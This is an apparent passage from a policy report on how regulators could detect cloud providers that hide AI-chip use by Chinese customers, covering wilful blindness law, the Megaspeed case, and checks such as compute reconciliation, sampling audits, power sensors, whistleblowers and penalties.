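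US officials already count obstruction against a company. According to the Federal Register's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024), the Commerce Department restricted one company partly because its "dilatory, evasive, or misleading behavior" had prevented inspections or made them inaccurate. The department also accused the company of diverting American goods to Russia. A cloud provider that refuses an inspection to protect its customers' privacy has a more plausible excuse than most importers, so officials would find it harder to call the refusal evasive.

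### When not asking pays

The November 2026 rule depends on whether a company has "knowledge" of who will use the chips. A provider that asks about ownership and learns that a customer's parent company is in Shanghai must apply for a licence or give up the customer. If the law counted only actual knowledge, a provider with a similar customer could avoid that choice and keep the income by not asking.

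Courts deal with this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats someone who deliberately avoids a fact as if they knew it. The US Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011):

- The person must believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists.
- The person must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

In that case, a Hong Kong company had copied a French firm's deep fryer. It hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that the design was a copy. The lawyer found no problem, and the Court held that the company had been wilfully blind. A data centre could do much the same thing by commissioning a background check on its customer and withholding emails that mention Shanghai from the investigator.

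In 2003, a federal appeals court applied the doctrine of willful blindness to encryption. Aimster, a file-sharing service, encrypted its users' traffic and argued that it couldn't know which songs they were copying. Judge Richard Posner rejected the argument, ruling that a service can't escape liability by using encryption to avoid learning about unlawful use. Aimster had more or less invited its users to copy music, so the case doesn't threaten a provider that sells confidential computing to banks and hospitals. But a provider that moved one suspect customer onto encrypted machines just after regulators began asking questions would have reason to worry.

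In a large company, the employee who suspects something may not be the one who has to report it. In 1987 an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew. Other courts have been wary of doing this. Cloud providers can face the same problem because one way to protect customers' privacy is to separate the monitoring team from the sales team, and the monitoring team may then never hear what a customer told the sales team.

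Wilful blindness doesn't cover everyone who fails to ask questions, because the Supreme Court said in *Global-Tech* that recklessness and negligence were not enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security has long warned exporters not to "self-blind", and says that a policy of avoiding bad news will usually count against them. For a provider that never became suspicious, the due diligence duty in the November rule matters more than wilful blindness.

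### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore neocloud, is at the centre of the largest current scandal about AI chips and China. It began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company backed by state investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*, summarising a New York Times investigation. Megaspeed won Nvidia's "stamp of approval" within four days of its creation and became the chipmaker's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a photo caption in Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Four days seems very little time to trace a new company's owners, though what Nvidia checked isn't public.

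By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 chips. These figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to a news report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese companies, including Alibaba.

Reuters obtained records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. Its report, which AsiaOne published as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars), describes two large deals with Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore: a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The records don't identify who ultimately used the machines or show any hardware reaching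 China.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export violations. *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the government's account. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month American agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

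One reason to suspect Megaspeed is that it seems to have imported more hardware than its declared data centres could hold. Bloomberg reported this in 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* recounts it. A gap like this is a good reason to inspect but doesn't prove smuggling, because chips can be stored in a warehouse while a data centre is being built.

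Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request. They found server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked, but no AI chips, according to *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). Investigators reportedly believe much of the hardware went on to China, possibly by private jet. All of this comes from one anonymous official.

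The physical evidence is stronger for a data centre in Shanghai. In November 2026 the company Shanghai Shuoyao pledged hardware as security for a loan, and the filing listed the serial number of a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, which have always been illegal to ship to China without a US licence. Bloomberg found the filing, and The Business Times carried its report in 2026 as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced the equipment to a customer in Malaysia and said it didn't know how the equipment had reached Shanghai, according to *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer* (The Jerusalem Post).

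At least one restricted rack probably reached China, because even if the borrower exaggerated its collateral, it would be odd to invent a serial number that the manufacturer could trace. The site's ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed don't prove that Megaspeed sent the rack. Shuoyao calls its dealings with Megaspeed "ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

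On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List, its register of restricted companies. They can now get American chips only with a licence, which the department will refuse by default. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department didn't say in its notice that any diversion took place.

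Singapore's police opened their own investigation in February 2025. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), published by the Ministry of Home Affairs, shows how hard it is to prove that records are false. Companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the declarations. Singaporean documents couldn't establish this, so the police needed records from the countries where the servers' journey had started and ended. Super Micro, an American server supplier, gave them limited cooperation, and the ministry says that repeated requests for American help with the company produced little.

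In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed any offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. A country can hardly tell whether a declaration is false without records from the next country along the route, and suspects can leave while it waits for those records.

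Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it obeys all applicable laws. It says Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it cooperated with the American inspections. It has hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says the subsidiary never diverted chips in violation of US rules. Nvidia repeatedly said it had found no evidence of diversion, according to Thairath Online, a Thai news site.

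Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He isn't related to Alice Huang, but he had an affair with her, and reports about it led him to resign on November 12. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Several news organisations have reported that officials suspect her of working with Chinese intelligence, which China denies and Reuters could not verify. Jensen Huang told the senators that he had never given her confidential information.

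NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that Huang acknowledged for the first time in his testimony that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a customer that it thought was sending them on to China or was going to. He also said he had not believed that Megaspeed was doing so. These carefully worded statements are about belief, and they could be true whether Nvidia checked thoroughly or very little, so they don't settle whether it should have known more.

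When a senator asked about companies that rent out Nvidia chips to others, possibly including China's military, Jensen Huang replied that identifying the end users was difficult because "they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also said that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, its biggest regional customer, including some that it had learned about from recent news reports. Nvidia's own checks had evidently missed those companies, though this may have been only carelessness.

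A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17. Singapore's prime minister said on November 24 that his country would keep investigating, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

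### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, opened it by listing smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access together as ways to "evade or outright violate" export controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But renting a Blackwell rack in Malaysia to a Chinese company was generally lawful until November 19, 2026, although sending the same rack to Shanghai without a licence was already a crime. Most of what the leaked Megaspeed records describe could therefore have been legal when it happened.

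The Apex deals show why it can be hard to tell a purchase from a rental. Apex's deposit came to about $3.45 million per system, which was also about the price per system in the other deal. If the machines were similar, Apex paid their entire cost before using them. A customer that does that looks more like a buyer than a tenant, and since 2023 a company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence to receive such chips even outside China. But a small neocloud can't easily raise $2 billion to build for one customer, and might reasonably ask that customer to carry the risk. To tell whether Apex was buying or renting, an investigator would need to know who controlled the machines and who would keep them when the contract ended.

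The distinction matters less under the November rule. Even if each of the 440 Blackwell systems held only eight chips, together they would exceed the new threshold more than tenfold, so a data centre would also need a licence to rent them to Alibaba.

There is little public evidence of smuggling on this scale. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.3% of the value of the hardware that Megaspeed reportedly imported. Large smugglers may be better at avoiding trade records, or Megaspeed may have kept most of its chips where it said it did. The census that Megaspeed has commissioned could help show which explanation is right, but Megaspeed is paying for it.

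Investigators and journalists studied Megaspeed using customs records, loan documents and leaked contracts. None of the public evidence came from a provider's report about a customer. No rule required Megaspeed to report its customers' workloads, so the case can't show whether workload classification or reporting rules would work. It does suggest that a government could read a provider's contracts for billions of dollars of hardware and still not know who was using the hardware.

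### A secret signal to a customer

A provider may also deceive one government to benefit another. In October 2025 The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Google and Amazon had agreed to warn Israel secretly when foreign authorities obtained its data. The alleged agreement was part of Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion the two companies won in 2021. If a court or agency obtained Israeli data and forbade the company to tell Israel, the company would send the Israeli government a small payment whose amount indicated the country involved. The report relied on leaked documents, including some from Israel's finance ministry.

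Amazon said it had no process for getting around its confidentiality obligations when it received a lawful order. Google denied that it would evade its legal duties to the United States or any other country. Israel's finance ministry said it was baseless to suggest that Israel makes companies break the law. These denials don't quite settle whether the contract contains such a clause, since a company could sign one and never act on it. The Guardian described the deal's terms but did not identify any payment either company had made under them.

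The allegation concerns stored data and secret legal orders, so it isn't evidence that either company has misreported anyone's computing. It also involves a government customer with unusual bargaining power. But if it is true, a provider could give a regulator accurate information and still ruin an investigation by alerting the customer. That would be a serious problem for any scheme that delays notice to customers. A regulator couldn't discover such a promise by reading a provider's standard terms, because the largest customers negotiate their own. The regulator could require providers to disclose any private agreement about warning customers and penalize them for leaving one out.

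## Checking a provider without relying on its word

A regulator who suspects that a provider's records are false has to compare them with something the provider doesn't control. A good first check is the number of chips in a building, which limits how much computing anyone could have done there.

### Making the hours add up

Capacity reconciliation compares the work a provider declares with the work its chips could have done. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s. In a 30-day month, or 720 hours, they can supply

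10,000 × 720 = 7,200,000 chip-hours.

The provider declares that customers used 6.1 million of these hours and that chips stood idle for another 0.5 million. That leaves 0.6 million unexplained, which is the same as

600,000 ÷ 720 ≈ 833 chips

working all month on something the provider hasn't mentioned.

Under the November 2026 rule, 758 H100s are enough to cross the licence threshold, so a Chinese customer with access to the 833 missing chips would be above it. At 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, those chips could do about 8.5 × 10²³ operations in the month and would reach the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations in just under a year.

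The explanation may also be ordinary. Chips break, engineers take machines offline for updates, and a provider may have left those hours out of both of its figures. Even careful records contain some error. If these are accurate to within 2%, the error could be 144,000 chip-hours, equal to 200 chips running for 30 days. For a provider with a million chips, 2% would be 20,000 chips, so a percentage tolerance would let the largest companies hide the most computing. It would be better to reconcile each building's figures separately and set the tolerance as a number of chips.

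The method needs a reliable inventory. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments gave them access. Inspectors would have to record serial numbers or visit several sites on the same day, since a provider that had secretly sold some of its chips could otherwise show them the same chips twice. Baker and colleagues also propose tracing random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. This would help find chips that never reached a declared data centre, which counts inside declared data centres would miss.

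The regulator also needs a source other than the provider's billing system for the hours. Customers could confirm how much time they bought, much as an auditor writes to a company's debtors to ask what they owe. The regulator can check the idle hours with electricity meters. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, while one at full load drew about 370. A meter on the rack would make it hard for a provider to pass off busy chips as idle.

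Undeclared work is much harder to detect on chips that are supposed to be busy. A provider could declare that a job needed 3,000 chips when 2,500 would have done, and use the other 500 for something else. The declared hours would still account for all 3,000 chips, and their power use would be consistent with busy chips. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared jobs that ran more slowly than they should have, but they list estimating how fast a job should run as an unsolved problem.

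How much a provider could hide this way depends on how busy its chips are with declared work. A fully occupied chip has no time for hidden work, and an idle one has no declared work to account for the extra electricity. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that the worst case comes when declared work takes up about 42% of a chip's capacity. A power meter then can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. If inspectors repeat the declared work on their own hardware, the figure falls to 0.34 if they know the clock speed of the provider's chip, but stays at about 1 if they don't. A power meter doesn't show clock speed, and nobody can yet reliably check it from outside. These results come from individual chips, and there is no equivalent formula for a whole building.

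Reconciliation also can't detect when a provider reports the right number of chip-hours but misdescribes how they were used. The total would still match if a provider reported that a Chinese customer spent 1.2 million chip-hours recommending videos, which the November rule exempts, when the customer had actually spent them training a language model.

Customers lose little confidentiality in these checks. The regulator needs a list of workloads and the hours for each, and can use code numbers instead of names unless something looks wrong. The provider reveals more, because the figures show how much capacity it failed to sell.

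### Auditing a random sample

To catch false descriptions, inspectors have to examine individual records, and they can't examine them all. If 2% of the records are false and inspectors check 100 at random, the chance that they pick at least one false record is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

With 149 checks, the chance rises to 95%.

This assumes that inspectors can recognise a false record, so they need to test each record against evidence the provider didn't create. That evidence could be a bank payment, the customer's own account of the work, traffic figures from a telecoms company, or readings from a sensor the inspectors installed. If inspectors could expose only half of the false records they checked, the 87% would fall to 63%. If they had only the provider's own logs, it might fall almost to zero, since a provider that invents a description can also invent a matching log.

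If a provider falsifies only one record out of 5,000, checking 100 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. But the false record is probably large, because few people would risk a penalty to hide a small workload. Inspectors should therefore choose records in proportion to their chip-hours. If the false record covers 10% of all the hours, 30 checks chosen this way have about a 96% chance of including it. The provider could instead spread the lie over many small records, but then more of its records would be false and more of its staff would probably have to know.

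If 3% of honest records fail the test because somebody mistyped a date or a number, a sample of 100 will contain about three of these mistakes and two real lies. A failed check is therefore a reason to ask questions, but not yet to punish anyone.

The provider must hand over its complete list before it learns which records the inspectors will choose, as in the AFTUNE scheme for checking training runs. Reconciliation can reveal a workload that isn't on the list, which the audit can't do. A provider with a secret training run must either attach the run's hours to some record, where inspectors may find them in an audit, or leave them out and explain why its totals fall short.

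An audit of 100 records out of 5,000 does not examine most customers' records. But choosing records by size means inspectors will examine those of the biggest customers nearly every time. These customers have the most valuable secrets, so they would have good reason to insist that inspectors report only whether a record passed.

### A sensor on the power cable

Some of the independent evidence could come from a sensor that measures the current flowing into a chip, like the one Kimpson used in November 2026 to detect undeclared work on an H200. The sensor clamps around the power cable and takes about 200,000 readings a second. Kimpson modelled an operator who controls all the software on the chip but can't touch the sensor.

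Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, ran a small language model, trained one, or did work unrelated to AI. The detector used an isolation forest to model the permitted idling and inference. This method splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each reading from the rest, with unusual readings needing fewer. The alarm threshold was the level that 95% of readings in a second set of recordings of permitted work stayed below.

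The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows of prohibited training, even when Kimpson used one of five disguises. None of the disguises was designed to beat this detector. Kimpson measured the rate on recordings made during development, but the tests of continuous monitoring used data from a new day.

The method is weakest when the inspectors record permitted work, because the provider runs the chip during the recording. The recordings that set the threshold contained 340 windows, a little under half an hour. When Kimpson added 90 seconds (18 windows) of training to them, the detector completely missed a training run that shared the chip with inference. When training made up 7% of the examples the detector learned from, it missed ordinary training too. Neither change made it raise more alarms on permitted work, so the inspectors would have had no reason to doubt it.

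Inspectors could test the monitor by running some training themselves and checking that it raises an alarm. This would expose a badly broken monitor, such as the detector that flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training when Kimpson left idling out of the examples but included it in the threshold recordings. The detector with 90 seconds of contamination would pass, however, because it still caught undisguised training more than 99% of the time. Inspectors would have to test with something close to the hidden work they are worried about. They would also have to watch the original recording being made over several days, because a detector that relied on a four-minute sample from one day flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

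An alarm means only that the chip did something that wasn't in the recording. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, so the method is a poor fit for ordinary cloud rental, where customers start new programs every day without telling anyone. It would suit machines that a provider has promised to use for one purpose, such as answering questions with a particular model. The customer would have to let inspectors witness that work, but the inspectors would record the electrical current, not the questions or answers.

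### From one chip to a data centre

Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters on one chip. A training run that would worry a regulator would use a model hundreds or thousands of times larger, on thousands of chips. Nobody has shown that one sensor can monitor several chips, and putting a sensor on each of 10,000 chips would take a lot of work.

It would be easier to measure the power of a whole building. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the meter had to take at least two readings a second, because with one it detected only about a third of training runs. Each reading also had to average the power over no more than half a second. A utility meter that records a total every 15 minutes would be useless for this, but a purpose-built instrument could easily take readings fast enough.

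Training may be easier to detect from power draw in a large cluster than on a single chip. On one A100, the rhythm of training changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, but the swings should be much larger across a whole building, where thousands of chips pause together.

A provider could hide that rhythm with batteries that charged while the chips paused and discharged while they computed, so that a meter outside recorded a steady load. The batteries would cost money and wear out, but they wouldn't slow training. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test this method. Installing batteries would also be hard to call suspicious, because the power swings cause trouble for the electricity grid and an honest operator may want to smooth them. To detect the rhythm, inspectors would have to put their meter between the batteries and the chips.

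The simulation also needs checking. Its training part is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and haven't compared it with real data. They plan to measure real training on many chips but don't yet have the equipment. Until someone takes those measurements, a building's power record seems good enough to prompt an inspection but not to support a penalty.

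Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting what the machines can do, so that there is less to detect. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text to and from users would fit through the slow connection, but the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange in training would not. The inspectors would check cables and switches and learn almost nothing about customers' work. A provider couldn't use such a site for large training runs, so this only suits capacity set aside for inference.

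### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking what large AI data centres do. They call them "layers" because each one, if fully developed, could work without the others. They had in mind agreements between governments, in which a whole state might be lying, so a commercial provider should usually be easier to check. The last column of the table assumes that nobody has added special protection for customers.

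| Layer | What it adds if the provider lies | What it could expose of customers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed logs of what ran, which the provider can't change unless it breaks the chip's security | Code, data and models |
| Taps on the network between chips | A separate copy of the traffic to compare with the declared work | Pieces of data and models, if the traffic is unencrypted |
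| Physical sensors, combined with re-running samples | Measurements that don't pass through the provider's software | Timing and type of work from the sensors; code, data and models from the re-runs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Someone who knows that a record is false | Whatever the employee has seen |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Whatever the questions touch on |
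| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the provider's help | Potentially anything, without the customer's knowledge |

The technical layers provide the most information and also pose the greatest risk to confidentiality. Baker and colleagues propose limiting that risk by analysing the data in the same kind of jointly guarded cluster they recommend for re-running training.

Security features inside chips give the best view, but researchers keep finding vulnerabilities in them, including 55 in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024, according to Intel figures that Baker and colleagues cite. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps avoid this problem because they are separate devices that both sides can take apart and inspect. But the best taps would sit between individual chips, so manufacturers would have to redesign their hardware.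 These taps would also need unencrypted traffic or the customer's key, and many customers would refuse to provide either.

A provider that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so the regulator has to know that declared work happened as described and followed the rules, that the known chips did nothing else, and that there are no hidden chips. Perfect logs from every chip in Malaysia would be of little use if the provider had more chips in a building nobody knew about. Satellite pictures might show the building, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues treat such images as a supplement, because someone could put the machines underground or under water.

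The same checks may reveal a violation without showing whether the provider or its customer was to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest settling this with reporting duties. A provider is closer to its machines than any inspector and should notice most violations sooner, so its failure to report one would count against it. That seems fair when a customer uses twice as many chips as it declared, but it would be unfair if the customer had used confidential computing to hide what the provider was supposed to notice.

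### Employees who talk

The three layers that depend on people need little new technology, so a government could start with them. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the technical report for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 in the one for Google's Gemini. A developer would struggle to keep that many people quiet, but a provider disguising one customer may need only a salesperson, a manager and someone in billing. Whistleblowers are therefore probably less reliable against providers than against developers.

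Employees can't report a false declaration if they have never seen it. Baker and colleagues propose a programme that would let staff read, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the regulator. An engineer who knew that a cluster had been busy all month would then notice if the company had declared it idle. Staff would also meet inspectors regularly in person, so that talking to one wouldn't mark anybody as an informer.

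Financial rewards may also encourage a provider's employees to report dishonesty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases, and Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill in 2025 to offer similar rewards for reporting violations of AI chip export controls. On a $300 million penalty, the reward would be at least $30 million, which is more than most billing staff would expect to earn by staying silent.

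A narrow reporting channel for employees also protects customers. Inspectors can ask whether a cluster ran anything that wasn't on the list, and an employee can answer yes or no without copying a file. Someone without such a channel may go to a journalist, as people with knowledge of the Israeli military's use of Azure did. The customer then has no control over what the public learns.

Interviews can yield information even from people who don't intend to reveal anything. Inspectors can question a salesperson and an engineer separately and compare their stories. But a small group can rehearse its answers, and a junior employee may honestly know nothing.

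### Examiners inside the building

Bank regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest American banks. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its employees, and it compared this arrangement to the bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto what METR reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

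A cloud provider could host examiners on similar terms. They would read usage records, sit in on compliance meetings, and ask engineers why a log had stopped. The provider could remove customers' names and security details from the published report, but not unwelcome findings. The regulator or a judge could settle disputes over redactions after reading the full text, to keep the provider from misusing this right.

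Examining a cloud provider would differ in two important ways. First, Anthropic was opening up its own work, whereas a provider's examiners would see the business of customers who hadn't invited them. The examiners should therefore have access to usage metadata and internal procedures but not to customer content. Second, Anthropic chose to let METR in, which a dishonest provider wouldn't do, so a government would have to make examiners a condition of doing business, at least for providers above a certain size. In the United States, this would again raise the question of whether the examiners count as part of the government, and so whether the Stored Communications Act lets them see customer records.

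Inspectors who work on site can still miss misconduct. Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for while examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency were working inside the bank. The agency admitted in 2017 that its staff had known of about 700 whistleblower complaints in early 2010 and hadn't followed them up properly. Examiners who spend years at one provider may come to trust its staff too much, which is a good reason to rotate examiners between providers every few years.

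### Conditions set by chip suppliers

Chip suppliers can demand information that a government would need a law to get. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its data centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia reportedly applied the requirement only to new contracts and had its sales staff pass it on orally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

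This rule is a weak check on providers. Nothing is in writing, so an outsider can't tell exactly what a provider agreed to. A neocloud with 100,000 chips could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, and one close to the limit would have a reason to record a Shanghai customer as Singaporean. By late November some sellers were reportedly refusing to supply any neocloud with Chinese customers. That leaves no share to calculate, but it gives providers even more reason to disguise those customers.

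Customer lists could be much more useful. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia wants to know who each neocloud's customers are, and how much capacity each customer needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also reportedly take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment.

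The lists would give Nvidia a private version of the shared register that governments lack, so it could spot a customer that splits its rentals between providers. But customers would lose confidentiality, and may never learn that their expansion plans had gone to a company that also supplies their competitors.

The lists also come from the providers, so a dishonest provider can leave a name out. Nvidia would have to check the lists, and its earlier checks missed several companies linked to Megaspeed. Nvidia, like the providers, would also find it harder to turn buyers away in a glut.

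### Fines or loss of supply

The TD Bank case helps show what penalties can do. In October 2024 the Canadian bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to launder money and to related offences, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. US prosecutors said that between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank's automated monitoring did not cover 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. The bank had held down spending on compliance while its business grew. Criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, in one case with the help of five employees.

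TD had compliance staff and software throughout but mostly failed to look for suspicious transactions, much as a reluctant cloud provider might. The bank had been warned about fines by the example of HSBC, which agreed in 2012 to pay $1.9 billion for similar failures. TD's penalty was roughly 40% of its 2023 profit, but it arrived years after the bank had started saving on compliance, and the managers who made those savings may well have expected to be gone by then.

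The regulators also barred TD's American retail business from growing beyond $434 billion in assets. A company can pay a fine and carry on, but a cap limits its business until it fixes the problem. TD soon suspended its medium-term financial targets. This suggests that investors and executives find a limit on growth harder to ignore than a fine, though it doesn't prove that the threat of a cap would have changed TD's behaviour earlier.

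For a cloud provider, the nearest equivalent is losing its supply of new chips. In the earlier example, where cooperating cost $60 million and the penalty was $300 million, the break-even chance of getting caught was 20%. If the provider also expected to lose $1 billion in profit because it couldn't buy new chips, the total penalty would be $1.3 billion and the break-even chance would fall below 5%. Better checks have the same effect as bigger penalties. If audits had an 87% chance of exposing the lie, a penalty of about $70 million would be enough.

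The threat of losing its chip supply works best against a neocloud that needs to keep growing. It matters less to a company that already has all the chips it wants or can buy them illegally. Downing reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. That price suggests that the restrictions are hurting buyers, but it also increases the reward for breaking them.

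A government could hardly cut off Amazon or Microsoft completely, because hospitals, banks and its own departments run on their machines, and both companies know it. It could more credibly stop chip deliveries to one region or building until the provider accounted for its computing hours, while letting existing customers stay. The decision should come from a body that must show its evidence and hear appeals. If Nvidia stops selling to a neocloud because of a rumour, an innocent provider may have no way to clear its name.

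Heavy penalties can also make a lie last longer. A compliance officer who finds that a colleague has been falsifying records for a year will be slow to report it if the company would lose its chips as a result. A provider that comes forward before anyone asks should therefore keep its supply of chips and pay a much smaller fine, as long as it hands over the true records.
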